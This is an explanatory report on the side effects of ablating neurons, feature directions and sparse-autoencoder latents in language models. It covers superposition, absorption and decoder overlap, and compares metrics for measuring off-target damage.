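# Side effects of ablating neurons, feature directions and sparse-autoencoder latents

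## Neurons, directions and sparse-autoencoder latents

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network and observing how its output changes. Researchers use it on language models to test whether a part matters for some behaviour, or to remove something from the model, such as hazardous biological knowledge or a habit of flattering the user. Either use can also cause unintended changes in other behaviour. These side effects may depend on whether the researcher ablates a single neuron, a direction in the space of the model's activations, or a latent of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components.

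### Neurons and the residual stream

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as the token's embedding. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the stream as a channel that all parts of the model share. Each attention head and each MLP (multilayer perceptron) block reads from the stream and adds its result back. Because these results accumulate, changing what one block writes can affect every later block.

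An MLP block has a hidden layer of its own, usually wider than the stream. In outline it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,a,$$

where $x$ is the vector from the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. A neuron is one coordinate $a_i$ of this hidden layer, taken after the nonlinearity. Even small models have a great many: the ones that Li and Subramani studied, with roughly two to four billion parameters, contain between 229,376 and 350,208. Zero ablation of a neuron sets $a_i$ to zero, and the block then stops writing $a_i$ times the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{out}}$ into the stream.

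Several studies instead use "neuron" for one coordinate of the residual stream, which this report calls a residual coordinate. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the two differ. The nonlinearity acts on each hidden coordinate separately, which gives a concept some reason to line up with one of those axes. The paper calls such axes a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for them. Nothing comparable singles out the axes of the residual stream, at least to a first approximation. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. The result of comparing latents with "neurons" can therefore depend on which of the two the researchers ablated.

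### Directions and superposition

A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent one concept. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if concepts correspond to directions. When several concepts are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction for concept $i$. The strengths may depend on the text in a very nonlinear way. In word embeddings, a well-known example of linear representation, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". A neuron is also a direction, lying along one axis of the space, but the directions that represent concepts usually spread over many neurons.

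A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at exact right angles, but far more if they may overlap a little. In superposition, a network uses such overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that this occurs in very small networks. They trained one network to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were present all the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept was present only rarely, the network stored more of them and let their directions overlap. Overlap causes interference, in which one active concept looks like faint activity in others, but this does little harm when concepts are rare because they seldom occur together.

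If a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, the concepts cannot each have their own neuron. Many neurons will then be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues were careful about how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but polysemantic neurons are certainly common in language models. GPT-4 could write short explanations that captured more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 (under 2 percent), according to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. As the post's title suggests, superposition and polysemanticity are different. A network with no more concepts than dimensions could still spread each concept over several neurons, which would make its neurons polysemantic without superposition.

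### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers can look for one direction at a time, for example by comparing activations on texts that do and do not contain a concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead searches for a whole dictionary of directions at once and needs no labels. It takes an activation vector $x$, expands it into a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the few entries that remain. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

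$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder. ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and the $b$ terms are learned constants. The second is the decoder, and it becomes easier to read as a sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and $e$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE does not reconstruct. A latent is one entry of $z$ together with its weights. Its encoder weights determine when it fires, and its decoder vector $d_i$ is the direction it then adds to the reconstruction.

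Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises the total activity of the latents, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. The $L_1$ penalty also pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping that penalty and keeping only the $k$ largest latents for each token.

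Much of the literature calls latents "features". In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues use "feature" for the idealised concept and "latent" for the unit in the SAE, because a latent may not match any concept. They describe a failure they call absorption, in which a latent seems to track a concept but fails to activate in some apparently arbitrary cases. Other concepts have no latent of their own. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model at Anthropic. The model could list every London borough, but in an SAE with 34 million latents they found latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. A researcher who ablates "the latent for X" may therefore leave much of X intact.

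### Ablating a latent inside a running model

The SAE is not part of the language model, so the researcher has to splice it in. The model runs as usual up to the layer on which the SAE was trained. The encoder computes $z$ from the activation $x$ there, the researcher sets the chosen entry $z_j$ to zero, and the decoder builds a new vector from what remains. The later layers then continue from that vector. What they receive depends on what happens to the error term:

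$$x' = x - z_j d_j \quad \text{(error kept)}, \qquad x' = x - z_j d_j - e \quad \text{(error dropped)}.$$

Templeton and colleagues kept the reconstruction error, as did Guo, Li and Chen (2026) in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. A set of latents can be ablated in the same way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the sum of $z_i d_i$ over the set from the residual stream. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, dropped the error by passing only the decoder's output to the rest of the model. They were amplifying latents rather than zeroing them, but both edits involve choosing whether to keep the error.

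Whether a researcher keeps or drops the error $e$ matters a great deal for side effects, because the error can be large. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35 percent in $e$. When Gao and colleagues replaced an activation in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE, without ablating any latents, the model's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. If a researcher drops the error, the measured damage therefore combines the effects of removing a latent and of a poor reconstruction. The fair baseline is then the model with the SAE in place and every latent untouched.

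If the error is kept, zero ablation has no effect at tokens where the latent is silent, because $z_j$ is already zero and $x'$ equals $x$. Clamping the latent does change the activations at those tokens, because it fixes the latent at a nonzero value where it would have been silent.

### Specific in activation and specific in intervention

People who call a unit "specific" or "monosemantic" may mean that it fires only for one concept (specificity in activation) or that removing it changes only one behaviour (specificity in intervention). Checking the first involves reading the texts on which the unit fires, while checking the second requires switching the unit off and testing the model's other behaviours.

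Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, also tested separately whether neurons fire on the concepts they are said to represent and whether they carry those concepts causally. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from among those whose GPT-4-written explanations had scored best. Even these neurons fired on 64 percent of the test strings that fitted their explanations, and only half of the strings on which they fired fitted. For the causal test, the researchers ran the model on one prompt while giving the neuron the value it had taken on another, and checked whether the answer changed to match. For instance, changing the value of a neuron that supposedly represents years should alter how the model continues "The year after 2023 is". They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts causally.

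*Scaling Monosemanticity* contains the best-known comparison between neurons and latents, but it compares only their activations. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Because the residual stream collects the output of all earlier MLP blocks, the latents might have been copies of earlier neurons. To check, they took a random subset of latents from their SAE with about one million latents and correlated each one's activity with that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82 percent of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

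That result shows that latents differ from neurons, but not that they are more specific. Templeton and colleagues tested specificity by comparing 100 random latents with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation for each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity on new text, and its predictions were significantly better for latents. Latents also scored higher when Claude 3 Opus rated how well the texts on which a unit fired matched the unit's description. This is good evidence that latents activate more specifically than neurons, although in the latents that the researchers examined closely, specificity declined as activation grew weaker. They also had trouble measuring whether a latent fires reliably whenever its concept appears. They did not ablate any neurons or latents in the comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, they clamped selected latents and saw the output change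 in the expected direction, but these experiments provide little evidence about what else changed.

Results in the appendix to Templeton and colleagues' paper are a reason not to infer how specific a latent's effects are from how specifically it fires. They ablated every active latent in turn on two prompts, and how strongly a latent fired correlated at only 0.12 with how much its removal changed the answer. On one prompt, which required the model to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most.

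Later work provides evidence of this gap beyond the two prompts. Arad and colleagues scored latents in two Gemma 2 models separately for how well they matched their input and how well they promoted the expected words in the output. Few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 activated reliably on the word "primary" (input score 0.82), but amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school". Another, in layer 22, had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair.

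Guo and colleagues argue that a model's behavior on ordinary text cannot, even in principle, determine how it will react to an ablation. An ablation can push activations to values that ordinary text doesn't produce, and two models that agree on every ordinary text could react differently there. In their experiments, linear probes fitted to ordinary activations correctly predicted whether zeroing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the right answer in only 17 to 35 percent of cases. Gradients, which measure the model's local sensitivity directly, were right in 91 to 97 percent. The probes did worse than chance, perhaps in part because a probe that reads only the last token implies no change for a latent that never fires there.

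All of this concerns whether a unit has the effect that its activations suggest. It does not settle how much ablating the unit harms unrelated behaviour. Units that activate more specifically should cause less of this harm, though the argument for this is incomplete. A polysemantic neuron fires on texts about many things, and zeroing it alters the computation on all of them. Zeroing a latent that fires only on texts about one concept leaves the computation on other texts unchanged, provided that the researcher keeps the error term. Similarly, removing a direction should remove little else if it represents one concept and overlaps only slightly with other directions. But processing text about one concept also requires grammar, reasoning and related facts, and the removed vector may overlap with the directions that carry them. A latent may also fire weakly on texts that researchers did not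 check.

Li and Subramani mention the expectation that SAE latents would be better units for isolating a task, but report preliminary evidence against it. Superposition theory still makes the testable prediction that, when two interventions weaken the target behaviour equally, removing a direction or latent should spare unrelated behaviour that removing neurons would harm.

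## A worked example of what each intervention removes

The argument for removing directions or latents rather than neurons is geometric. An example with two neurons and three concepts, small enough to check by hand, shows how each intervention affects concepts other than its target and how much a latent's advantage depends on its accuracy.

### The three formulas

Let each concept $k$ have a direction $d_k$ of length 1, and call the dot product $d_k \cdot x$ the readout of concept $k$. Suppose later layers use this readout to measure how strongly the concept is present, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which also added a constant and applied a ReLU. Every ablation subtracts some vector $v$ from $x$, so it changes the readout of concept $k$ by $-d_k \cdot v$.

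Zeroing neuron $j$ subtracts $x_j$ along the $j$-th axis. Removing a direction usually means projecting it out, which subtracts everything in $x$ that lies along $d_i$. Subtracting a latent, with the error kept, takes away $z_i d_i$. Assume for now that the latent's decoder vector is exactly the concept's direction. The readout of concept $k$ then changes by

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zeroing neuron } j:&\quad -x_j\, d_{kj}\\
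\text{projecting out } d_i:&\quad -(d_i\cdot x)(d_i\cdot d_k)\\
\text{subtracting latent } i:&\quad -z_i\,(d_i\cdot d_k)
\end{aligned}$$

where $d_{kj}$ is the $j$-th coordinate of $d_k$.

Projection and latent subtraction both depend on the overlap $d_i \cdot d_k$, and differ only in what multiplies it. In a projection the multiplier is $d_i \cdot x$, which is nonzero whenever anything in the activation overlaps with $d_i$, whether or not concept $i$ is present. In latent subtraction it is the latent's activity $z_i$, which the encoder can set to exactly zero. For example, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs trained for Google's Gemma 3 models in which each latent has a learned threshold and the encoder sets any value below it to zero. If the projection and the latent use the same vector, the encoder's ability to output zero is the only advantage of subtracting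 the latent.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Take the three directions

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=(-0.5,\,0.866),\qquad d_3=(-0.5,\,-0.866).$$

The three concepts' directions point 120 degrees apart, so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When concept 1 is active alone at strength 1, its readout is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. The network can therefore store three concepts in two neurons without interference, as long as only one is active at a time.

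Suppose a researcher wants to remove concept 2. Neuron 2 is the natural neuron to zero because it carries most of $d_2$. The table gives the share of each concept's readout that each intervention removes when that concept is active alone at strength 1.

| Intervention | Concept 1 | Concept 2 (target) | Concept 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroing neuron 2 | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| Projecting out $d_2$ | 25% | 100% | 25% |
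| Subtracting an ideal latent for concept 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Zeroing neuron 2 changes the readout of concept 2 by −0.866 × 0.866 = −0.75. The readout of concept 3 falls by the same amount, because its coordinate on neuron 2 has the same size and the sign cancels in the product. The two concepts now produce the same activation, (−0.5, 0), so no later layer can distinguish them. Zeroing neuron 1 as well would remove the rest of concept 2, but it would also erase everything else.

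Projecting out $d_2$ removes all of concept 2. It also removes a quarter of concept 1 and a quarter of concept 3, because each changes by −(−0.5)(−0.5) = −0.25. What remains of concepts 1 and 3 points in opposite directions, so later layers can still distinguish them. For each percentage point of concept 2 removed, zeroing neuron 2 removes one percentage point from the other concepts combined, while projection removes half a point. Zeroing a neuron is not always worse, though. For concept 1, it is the same operation as projecting out the direction, because $d_1$ lies exactly along neuron 1.

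The gap between the two interventions grows in wider layers. When concept $k$ is active alone, zeroing neuron $j$ removes a share $d_{kj}^2$ of its readout, and projecting out the target's direction $d_i$ removes a share $(d_i\cdot d_k)^2$. In a layer of 1,000 neurons where every direction is random, zeroing the 100 neurons that carry most of the target removes about 44 percent of it, along with about 10 percent of an average unrelated concept. Projecting out the target's direction removes all of the target and about 0.1 percent of the unrelated concept. The prediction from superposition theory rests mainly on this numerical difference, although real directions are not random and concepts with related meanings probably overlap more.

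The squared relationship for projection held in a small trained network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes an autoencoder that compresses colours into four dimensions, with red tied to a known direction during training. Suppressing that direction raised the error on red from 0 to 0.284, and the error across colours closely followed their squared similarity to red ($R^2$ = 0.99). Ablating the weights for red also damaged cyan, the colour opposite red. This may be because squaring removes the sign, so a full projection affects a concept pointing the opposite way as much as the target.

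Subtracting the ideal latent works better than projection because $z_2$ is 1 when concept 2 is present and 0 otherwise. It can still change another concept's readout when the two concepts occur together. When concepts 1 and 2 are both active, concept 2 interferes with the readout of concept 1 and lowers it to 0.5. Subtracting the latent raises that readout to 1, its value when concept 1 is alone, because it leaves the activation as it would have been without concept 2.

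### A latent that misfires

Now let latent 2 fire weakly, at 0.1, on an input that carries only concept 1. Zeroing it does almost no harm: the readout of concept 1 moves from 1 to 1.05. Clamping is another matter. If a researcher clamps latent $i$ to a value $c$ wherever it fires, the readout of concept $k$ changes by

$$(c - z_i)(d_i\cdot d_k).$$

Unlearning studies have used settings of about $c = -20$ where zeroing removed too little. With that setting, the change is (−20 − 0.1) × (−0.5) = 10.05, which raises the readout of concept 1 from 1 to 11.05. Concept 3 is absent from this input, but its readout goes from −0.5 to 9.55, so later layers would respond as if it were strongly present. The misfire that triggered this edit is so weak that zeroing would have changed each readout by only 0.05.

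The numbers in a real model are less extreme. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a set of test results for one SAE on Gemma-2-2B, lists an activation length of 149, so a shift of 20 units along a decoder vector of length 1 would be about 13 percent of the activation's length. Overlaps are also usually far below 0.5. At an overlap of 0.1, the same clamp shifts a readout by about 2, but it does so for every concept with that much overlap, on every token where the latent misfires.

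It is hard to measure how often latents misfire in a language model, because nobody has a list of the model's true concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on them. They scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature using F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) with recall (how often the latent fires when the feature is present). The best type of SAE reached about 0.88, while supervised linear probes averaged 0.974 on the most frequent features. Every feature was a linear direction, which suits SAEs, so latents in real models are unlikely to be more accurate.

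Allowing more latents to fire at once raised recall and lowered precision. In ablation, low recall leaves some of the target in place and low precision causes edits on unrelated text, so the sparsity setting partly determines which problem occurs. *A is for Absorption* found the same trade-off in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using latents that detect a word's first letter. Combining concepts seems to cause missed activations more than false ones. In the controlled linear experiments of *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), inputs that mixed two features rarely activated unexpected latents, but some latents that had fired for each feature alone stopped firing. This mild effect makes removal less complete without adding much collateral damage.

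### Decoder vectors that overlap

The formulas assumed that each decoder vector equals one concept's direction. If a decoder vector instead mixes several directions, subtracting the latent removes some of each, even when the encoder activates the latent on the right inputs. *A is for Absorption* cites an earlier example from Bussmann and colleagues, who trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes such results to mean that some superposition remains in the SAE's dictionary.

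One cause is the number of latents that may fire at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that decoder vectors mix correlated features when this number is too high or too low. Latents that contain pieces of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average overlap between decoder vectors rises as the number moves away from the correct one. Researchers can use this overlap as a warning sign because they can measure it without knowing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that an SAE can also mix features when it has fewer latents than the model has features, because putting several features into one latent can reduce its reconstruction error. They expect this to be the normal situation in language models.

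The latents that contribute most to the reconstruction appear to have the most near-duplicates (latents whose decoder vectors have a cosine above 0.7 with their own). In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and ranked latents by their average share of the total activity. In the median SAE, the top quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

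In one such pair, from Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. Their decoder vectors had a cosine of 0.74, and adding either vector to the model's activations changed its output in nearly the same way (the two effects had a cosine of 0.94). Zeroing only the first latent would leave the same signal in place after possessives. Clamping the first latent to −20 would shift the readout along the second latent's vector by about 15.

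### What the reconstruction leaves out

If the researcher drops the reconstruction error $e$, the readout of concept $k$ changes by a further $-d_k\cdot e$ on every token, whichever latent is the target. In Neuronpedia's results, the SAE's reconstructions are about 8 percent shorter than the original activations and explain 75 percent of their variance. Inserting the SAE raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. In the two-neuron example, a reconstruction of concept 1 that was 8 percent too short would reduce the concept's readout by 8 percent before any ablation.

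Keeping the error avoids this damage, but any part of the target concept that lies in $e$ survives the ablation. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found evidence that the error contains such structure. For SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear map from the original activation could often predict around half of the error vector, though the share varied from 15 to 72 percent. This suggests that SAEs miss whole regions of activation space. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their size. Larger SAEs also tended to have their largest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so scaling up reduces the damage without spreading it more evenly across tokens.

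Later work gives little reason to think that a smaller error means better latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, Matching Pursuit SAEs had the most accurate reconstructions but were poor at identifying the true features. *Sparse but Wrong* reports a case in which trained SAEs with mixed latents reconstructed the activations much better than an SAE built from the true features. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to reduce how much the model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the activation.

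### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace one broad latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation* gives the example of an SAE with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, but none for punctuation in general. *A is for Absorption* found a case in Gemma-2-2B, where one latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Splitting does little harm by itself, but removing the whole concept requires ablating a set of latents, and the misfires and overlaps of each one add to the side effects.

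Absorption is worse because it makes a latent's label misleading. Suppose that the word "short" activates two concepts, "starts with S" and "short", with directions $d_S$ and $d_{\text{short}}$ at right angles. An accurate SAE would need two latents for this word. Training rewards sparsity, so the SAE can do better with a single "short" latent that has the decoder vector $d_S + d_{\text{short}}$, while the "starts with S" latent stays silent. Subtracting the "short" latent then changes the readout of "starts with S" by

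$$-1\times(d_S+d_{\text{short}})\cdot d_S=-1,$$

which removes it completely. Zeroing the "starts with S" latent does nothing on this word. One ablation has a side effect that its label gives no hint of, and the other misses part of its target.

*A is for Absorption* demonstrated this both in a toy setting and in Gemma-2-2B. In the toy setting, an SAE recovered four features perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature fired only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. In Gemma-2-2B, the latent for "starts with S" fired on most such words but not on "short". The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe had learned for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent usually did, and so contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's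 ability to name the first letter. When the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent before ablating it, the effect disappeared. A small cosine therefore doesn't guarantee a small side effect, because the side effect depends on $z_i$ times the overlap.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, notes that absorption can also be partial, with the main latent often still firing weakly while other latents supply the rest. Matryoshka training, a later remedy, requires small subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the SAE to keep general concepts. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google used a version of it for its Gemma 3 SAEs because earlier work had shown that it reduces absorption. The SAEs that reached an F1 of 0.88 in the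 synthetic tests were also Matryoshka SAEs, so the method helps but does not produce ideal latents.

### Whether overlap predicts side effects in real models

In the formulas, the side effect on concept $k$ is proportional to $d_i\cdot d_k$. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar holds in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They chose pairs of latents with unrelated meanings but overlapping decoder vectors, then added one latent's vector to the model's activations. The next-word predictions moved towards words associated with the other latent, and moved more when the overlap was larger. This relationship held after they controlled for how similar the two latents were in meaning, although the effects were much weaker in GPT-2 small.

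This supports the basic mechanism, with some limits. The researchers added vectors rather than removing them, and recorded the most effective strength within a range for each prompt. Their results therefore show how much influence an overlap can have, probably more than an ordinary ablation would cause. Large overlaps were also uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 85 percent of pairs had a cosine below 0.1.

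Gong and colleagues also switched off single "neurons" (for SAEs on the residual stream, these are residual coordinates). Coordinates that contributed to more concepts generally affected the output more, except for a few that contributed to more than 500. Switching these off had less effect than switching off less polysemantic coordinates, but amplifying them had a very large effect.

A further complication is that later layers need not read a concept along the same direction in which earlier layers wrote it. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a version of the formula that allows for this. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the activity of some latent $k$ in a later layer, adding a small multiple $\alpha$ of $d_i$ changes it by approximately

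$$\alpha\,\nabla\phi_k(x)\cdot d_i.$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_k(x)$ replaces $d_k$. It varies between texts, so an edit that is harmless in one context can be harmful in another.

Duan then tested whether simple statistics could predict which latents would have large side effects. The test added the decoder vectors of 300 latents in each of four models and counted how many latents in a later layer moved noticeably, relative to the change in the model's output. Statistics on geometry, joint firing and direct effects on the output predicted side effects better than how often or how strongly a latent fired. Crowding among decoder vectors was the leading predictor only in GPT-2 small. The leading predictor in Pythia-70M was the breadth of a latent's direct effect on the output vocabulary, and in Gemma-2-2B it was the geometry of the encoder. Choosing latents by their predicted scores reduced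 side effects on new texts in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, and to some extent in Gemma-2-2B, but the reduction in Pythia-70M was not statistically clear.

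## How to measure the side effects of an intervention

Duan counted how many later latents an edit changed, but most researchers test the model's behaviour instead. Their choice of measure can decide which method looks best. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared steering methods, which push a model towards a behaviour by changing its activations, on eleven measures of side effects, and the ranking of the methods changed from one measure to the next. Damage also generally grew with the intended effect, so a weak method can look safe because it does little. Researchers therefore need several metrics, and controls that separate effects specific to the chosen unit from the effects of any edit to the model.

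### Target damage minus off-target damage

The simplest score for specificity subtracts the average unintended drop in accuracy from the intended one. *SAEBench* has a version called targeted probe perturbation (TPP). It uses one probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, for each of $m$ classes, such as professions. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after the researcher ablates the latents chosen for class $i$. Written so that a higher score is better,

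$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i (A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example with product reviews. Ablating the latents for books lowers the accuracy of the electronics probe from 75 to 70 percent and that of the home-supplies probe from 80 to 79 percent, an average off-target drop of 3 points. If the books probe lost 25 points, the score for books would be 25 − 3 = 22.

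An ablation that lowers the books probe's accuracy by 50 points and the other probes' accuracy by an average of 20 would score 30, the difference between the two. It would outscore an ablation that lowers the books probe's accuracy by 25 points and leaves the others unchanged, despite having larger side effects. The average can also hide severe damage to a single class, and the score doesn't measure effects outside the dataset. Finally, a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the model uses the information in its activations.

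TPP is also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. With 50 latents ablated, the mean score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 before the difference could be distinguished from noise. With 500 latents, the noise was much smaller, but scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use TPP to evaluate SAEs. Subtracting off-target damage still makes sense, but it is safer to measure effects using the model's own answers and several seeds.

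### Unrelated facts and exam questions

Locality measures whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly. For a set $U$ of such questions,

$$\text{Loc} = \frac{\text{number of questions in } U \text{ answered correctly after the edit}}{|U|}.$$

*The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained invented private details, such as social security numbers, into Gemma-2 models and then erased them. It used a locality score, based on the model's answers to unrelated questions, to measure side effects. It also measured how often the model failed to give the erased detail, both for the original question and for rephrasings. A locality score means little without the model's accuracy before the edit. It also depends heavily on which questions count as unrelated, because questions about distant topics will miss damage to facts closely related to the target. The score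 can also miss a large drop in a fact's probability if the model's top answer stays the same.

Exam accuracy works the same way with standard test questions. SAEBench uses it to score unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model. The forget questions cover hazardous biology and come from a test called WMDP. The retain questions come from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and cover subjects such as US history and computer science. SAEBench keeps only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every ordering of the options. It then tries 16 settings $s$ of the edit and reports

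$$\min_s A_{\text{forget}}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_{\text{retain}}(s) > 0.99.$$

SAEBench fixes the permitted side effects and measures how much of the target knowledge each SAE can remove within that limit, so that SAEs can be compared. Its retain questions, which test for side effects, cover subjects unrelated to biology, so the score misses damage to ordinary biology knowledge, where overlap with the target is probably greatest. Filtering also removes questions about knowledge the model holds less firmly, which an edit might damage first. Because the questions are multiple choice, the score can also miss damage to the model's writing.

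Small losses in exam accuracy are hard to detect too. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), adding a direction to a small model's activations lowered MMLU accuracy from 42.3 to 40.0 percent. On 1,000 questions, that drop is about one standard error.

### Cause and isolation

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a test in which the off-target behaviour lies very close to the target. Paris has a country, a language and a continent, and an edit to one of these should leave the others alone. Like the 2023 test of GPT-2 XL neurons, it swaps a unit's value between prompts instead of ablating the unit. Given its value from "Tokyo is a large city", a unit that carries the continent should change the completion of "Paris is in the continent of" from Europe to Asia. After the same swap, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with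 French. Over many such pairs,

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Cause} &= \text{share of target answers that change to the second entity's value},\\
\text{Iso} &= \text{share of other answers that keep the first entity's value},\\
\text{Disentangle} &= \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}),
\end{aligned}$$

where Iso is an average over the other attributes.

The Disentangle score is the average of Cause and Iso, so an edit that does nothing scores 0.5, with a Cause of 0 and an Iso of 1. Replacing the entire activation can also score about 0.5, with a high Cause and a low Iso. Researchers should therefore report Cause and Iso separately. A perfect score may be impossible because the model may not store two attributes separately (for example, a city's country determines its continent). Iso does not measure effects on grammar, reasoning or other entities. A good Iso score also does not guarantee that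 ablating the same unit is harmless, because swapping keeps the unit at values that real text produces, and ablation may not.

SAEBench's version of the test leaves out the reconstruction error because including it often lowered the Disentangle score by about 0.02. In Chanin's repeated runs, the Disentangle score was very stable, but two Cause scores, each from a single run, had to differ by 0.075 to be distinguishable.

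### Loss, predictions and logits

The broadest check is the model's prediction loss on general text. If $L$ is the average loss per token before the edit and $L'$ the loss after it, then

$$\Delta L = L' - L, \qquad \frac{\text{PPL}' - \text{PPL}}{\text{PPL}} = e^{\Delta L} - 1,$$

where PPL is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. An added loss of 0.05 raises perplexity by about 5 percent.

Averaging over all tokens hides concentrated damage. Suppose an edit adds 1 to the loss on text about chemistry, which makes up 0.5 percent of the sample. The average rises by only 0.005. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, so it can stay the same while the model's other predictions change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of predictions:

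$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $p'(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ before and after the edit. It has the opposite weakness, since it also counts harmless changes, such as a preference for a synonym.

Gao and colleagues proposed another measure, ablation sparsity, which concerns how few of the output logits an ablation changes. Logits are the scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, that the model converts into probabilities. A simple version takes the share that change by more than a threshold $\tau$, and an alternative avoids the threshold:

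$$\frac{\#\{v : |\Delta\ell_v| > \tau\}}{V} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\big(\sum_v |\Delta\ell_v|\big)^2}{V\sum_v \Delta\ell_v^2}.$$

Here $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\Delta\ell_v$ is the change in the logit of token $v$. If $m$ logits change by the same amount and the rest do not change, the second expression equals $m/V$. Adding a constant to every logit leaves all probabilities unchanged, so it makes sense to subtract the median change from each $\Delta\ell_v$ first.

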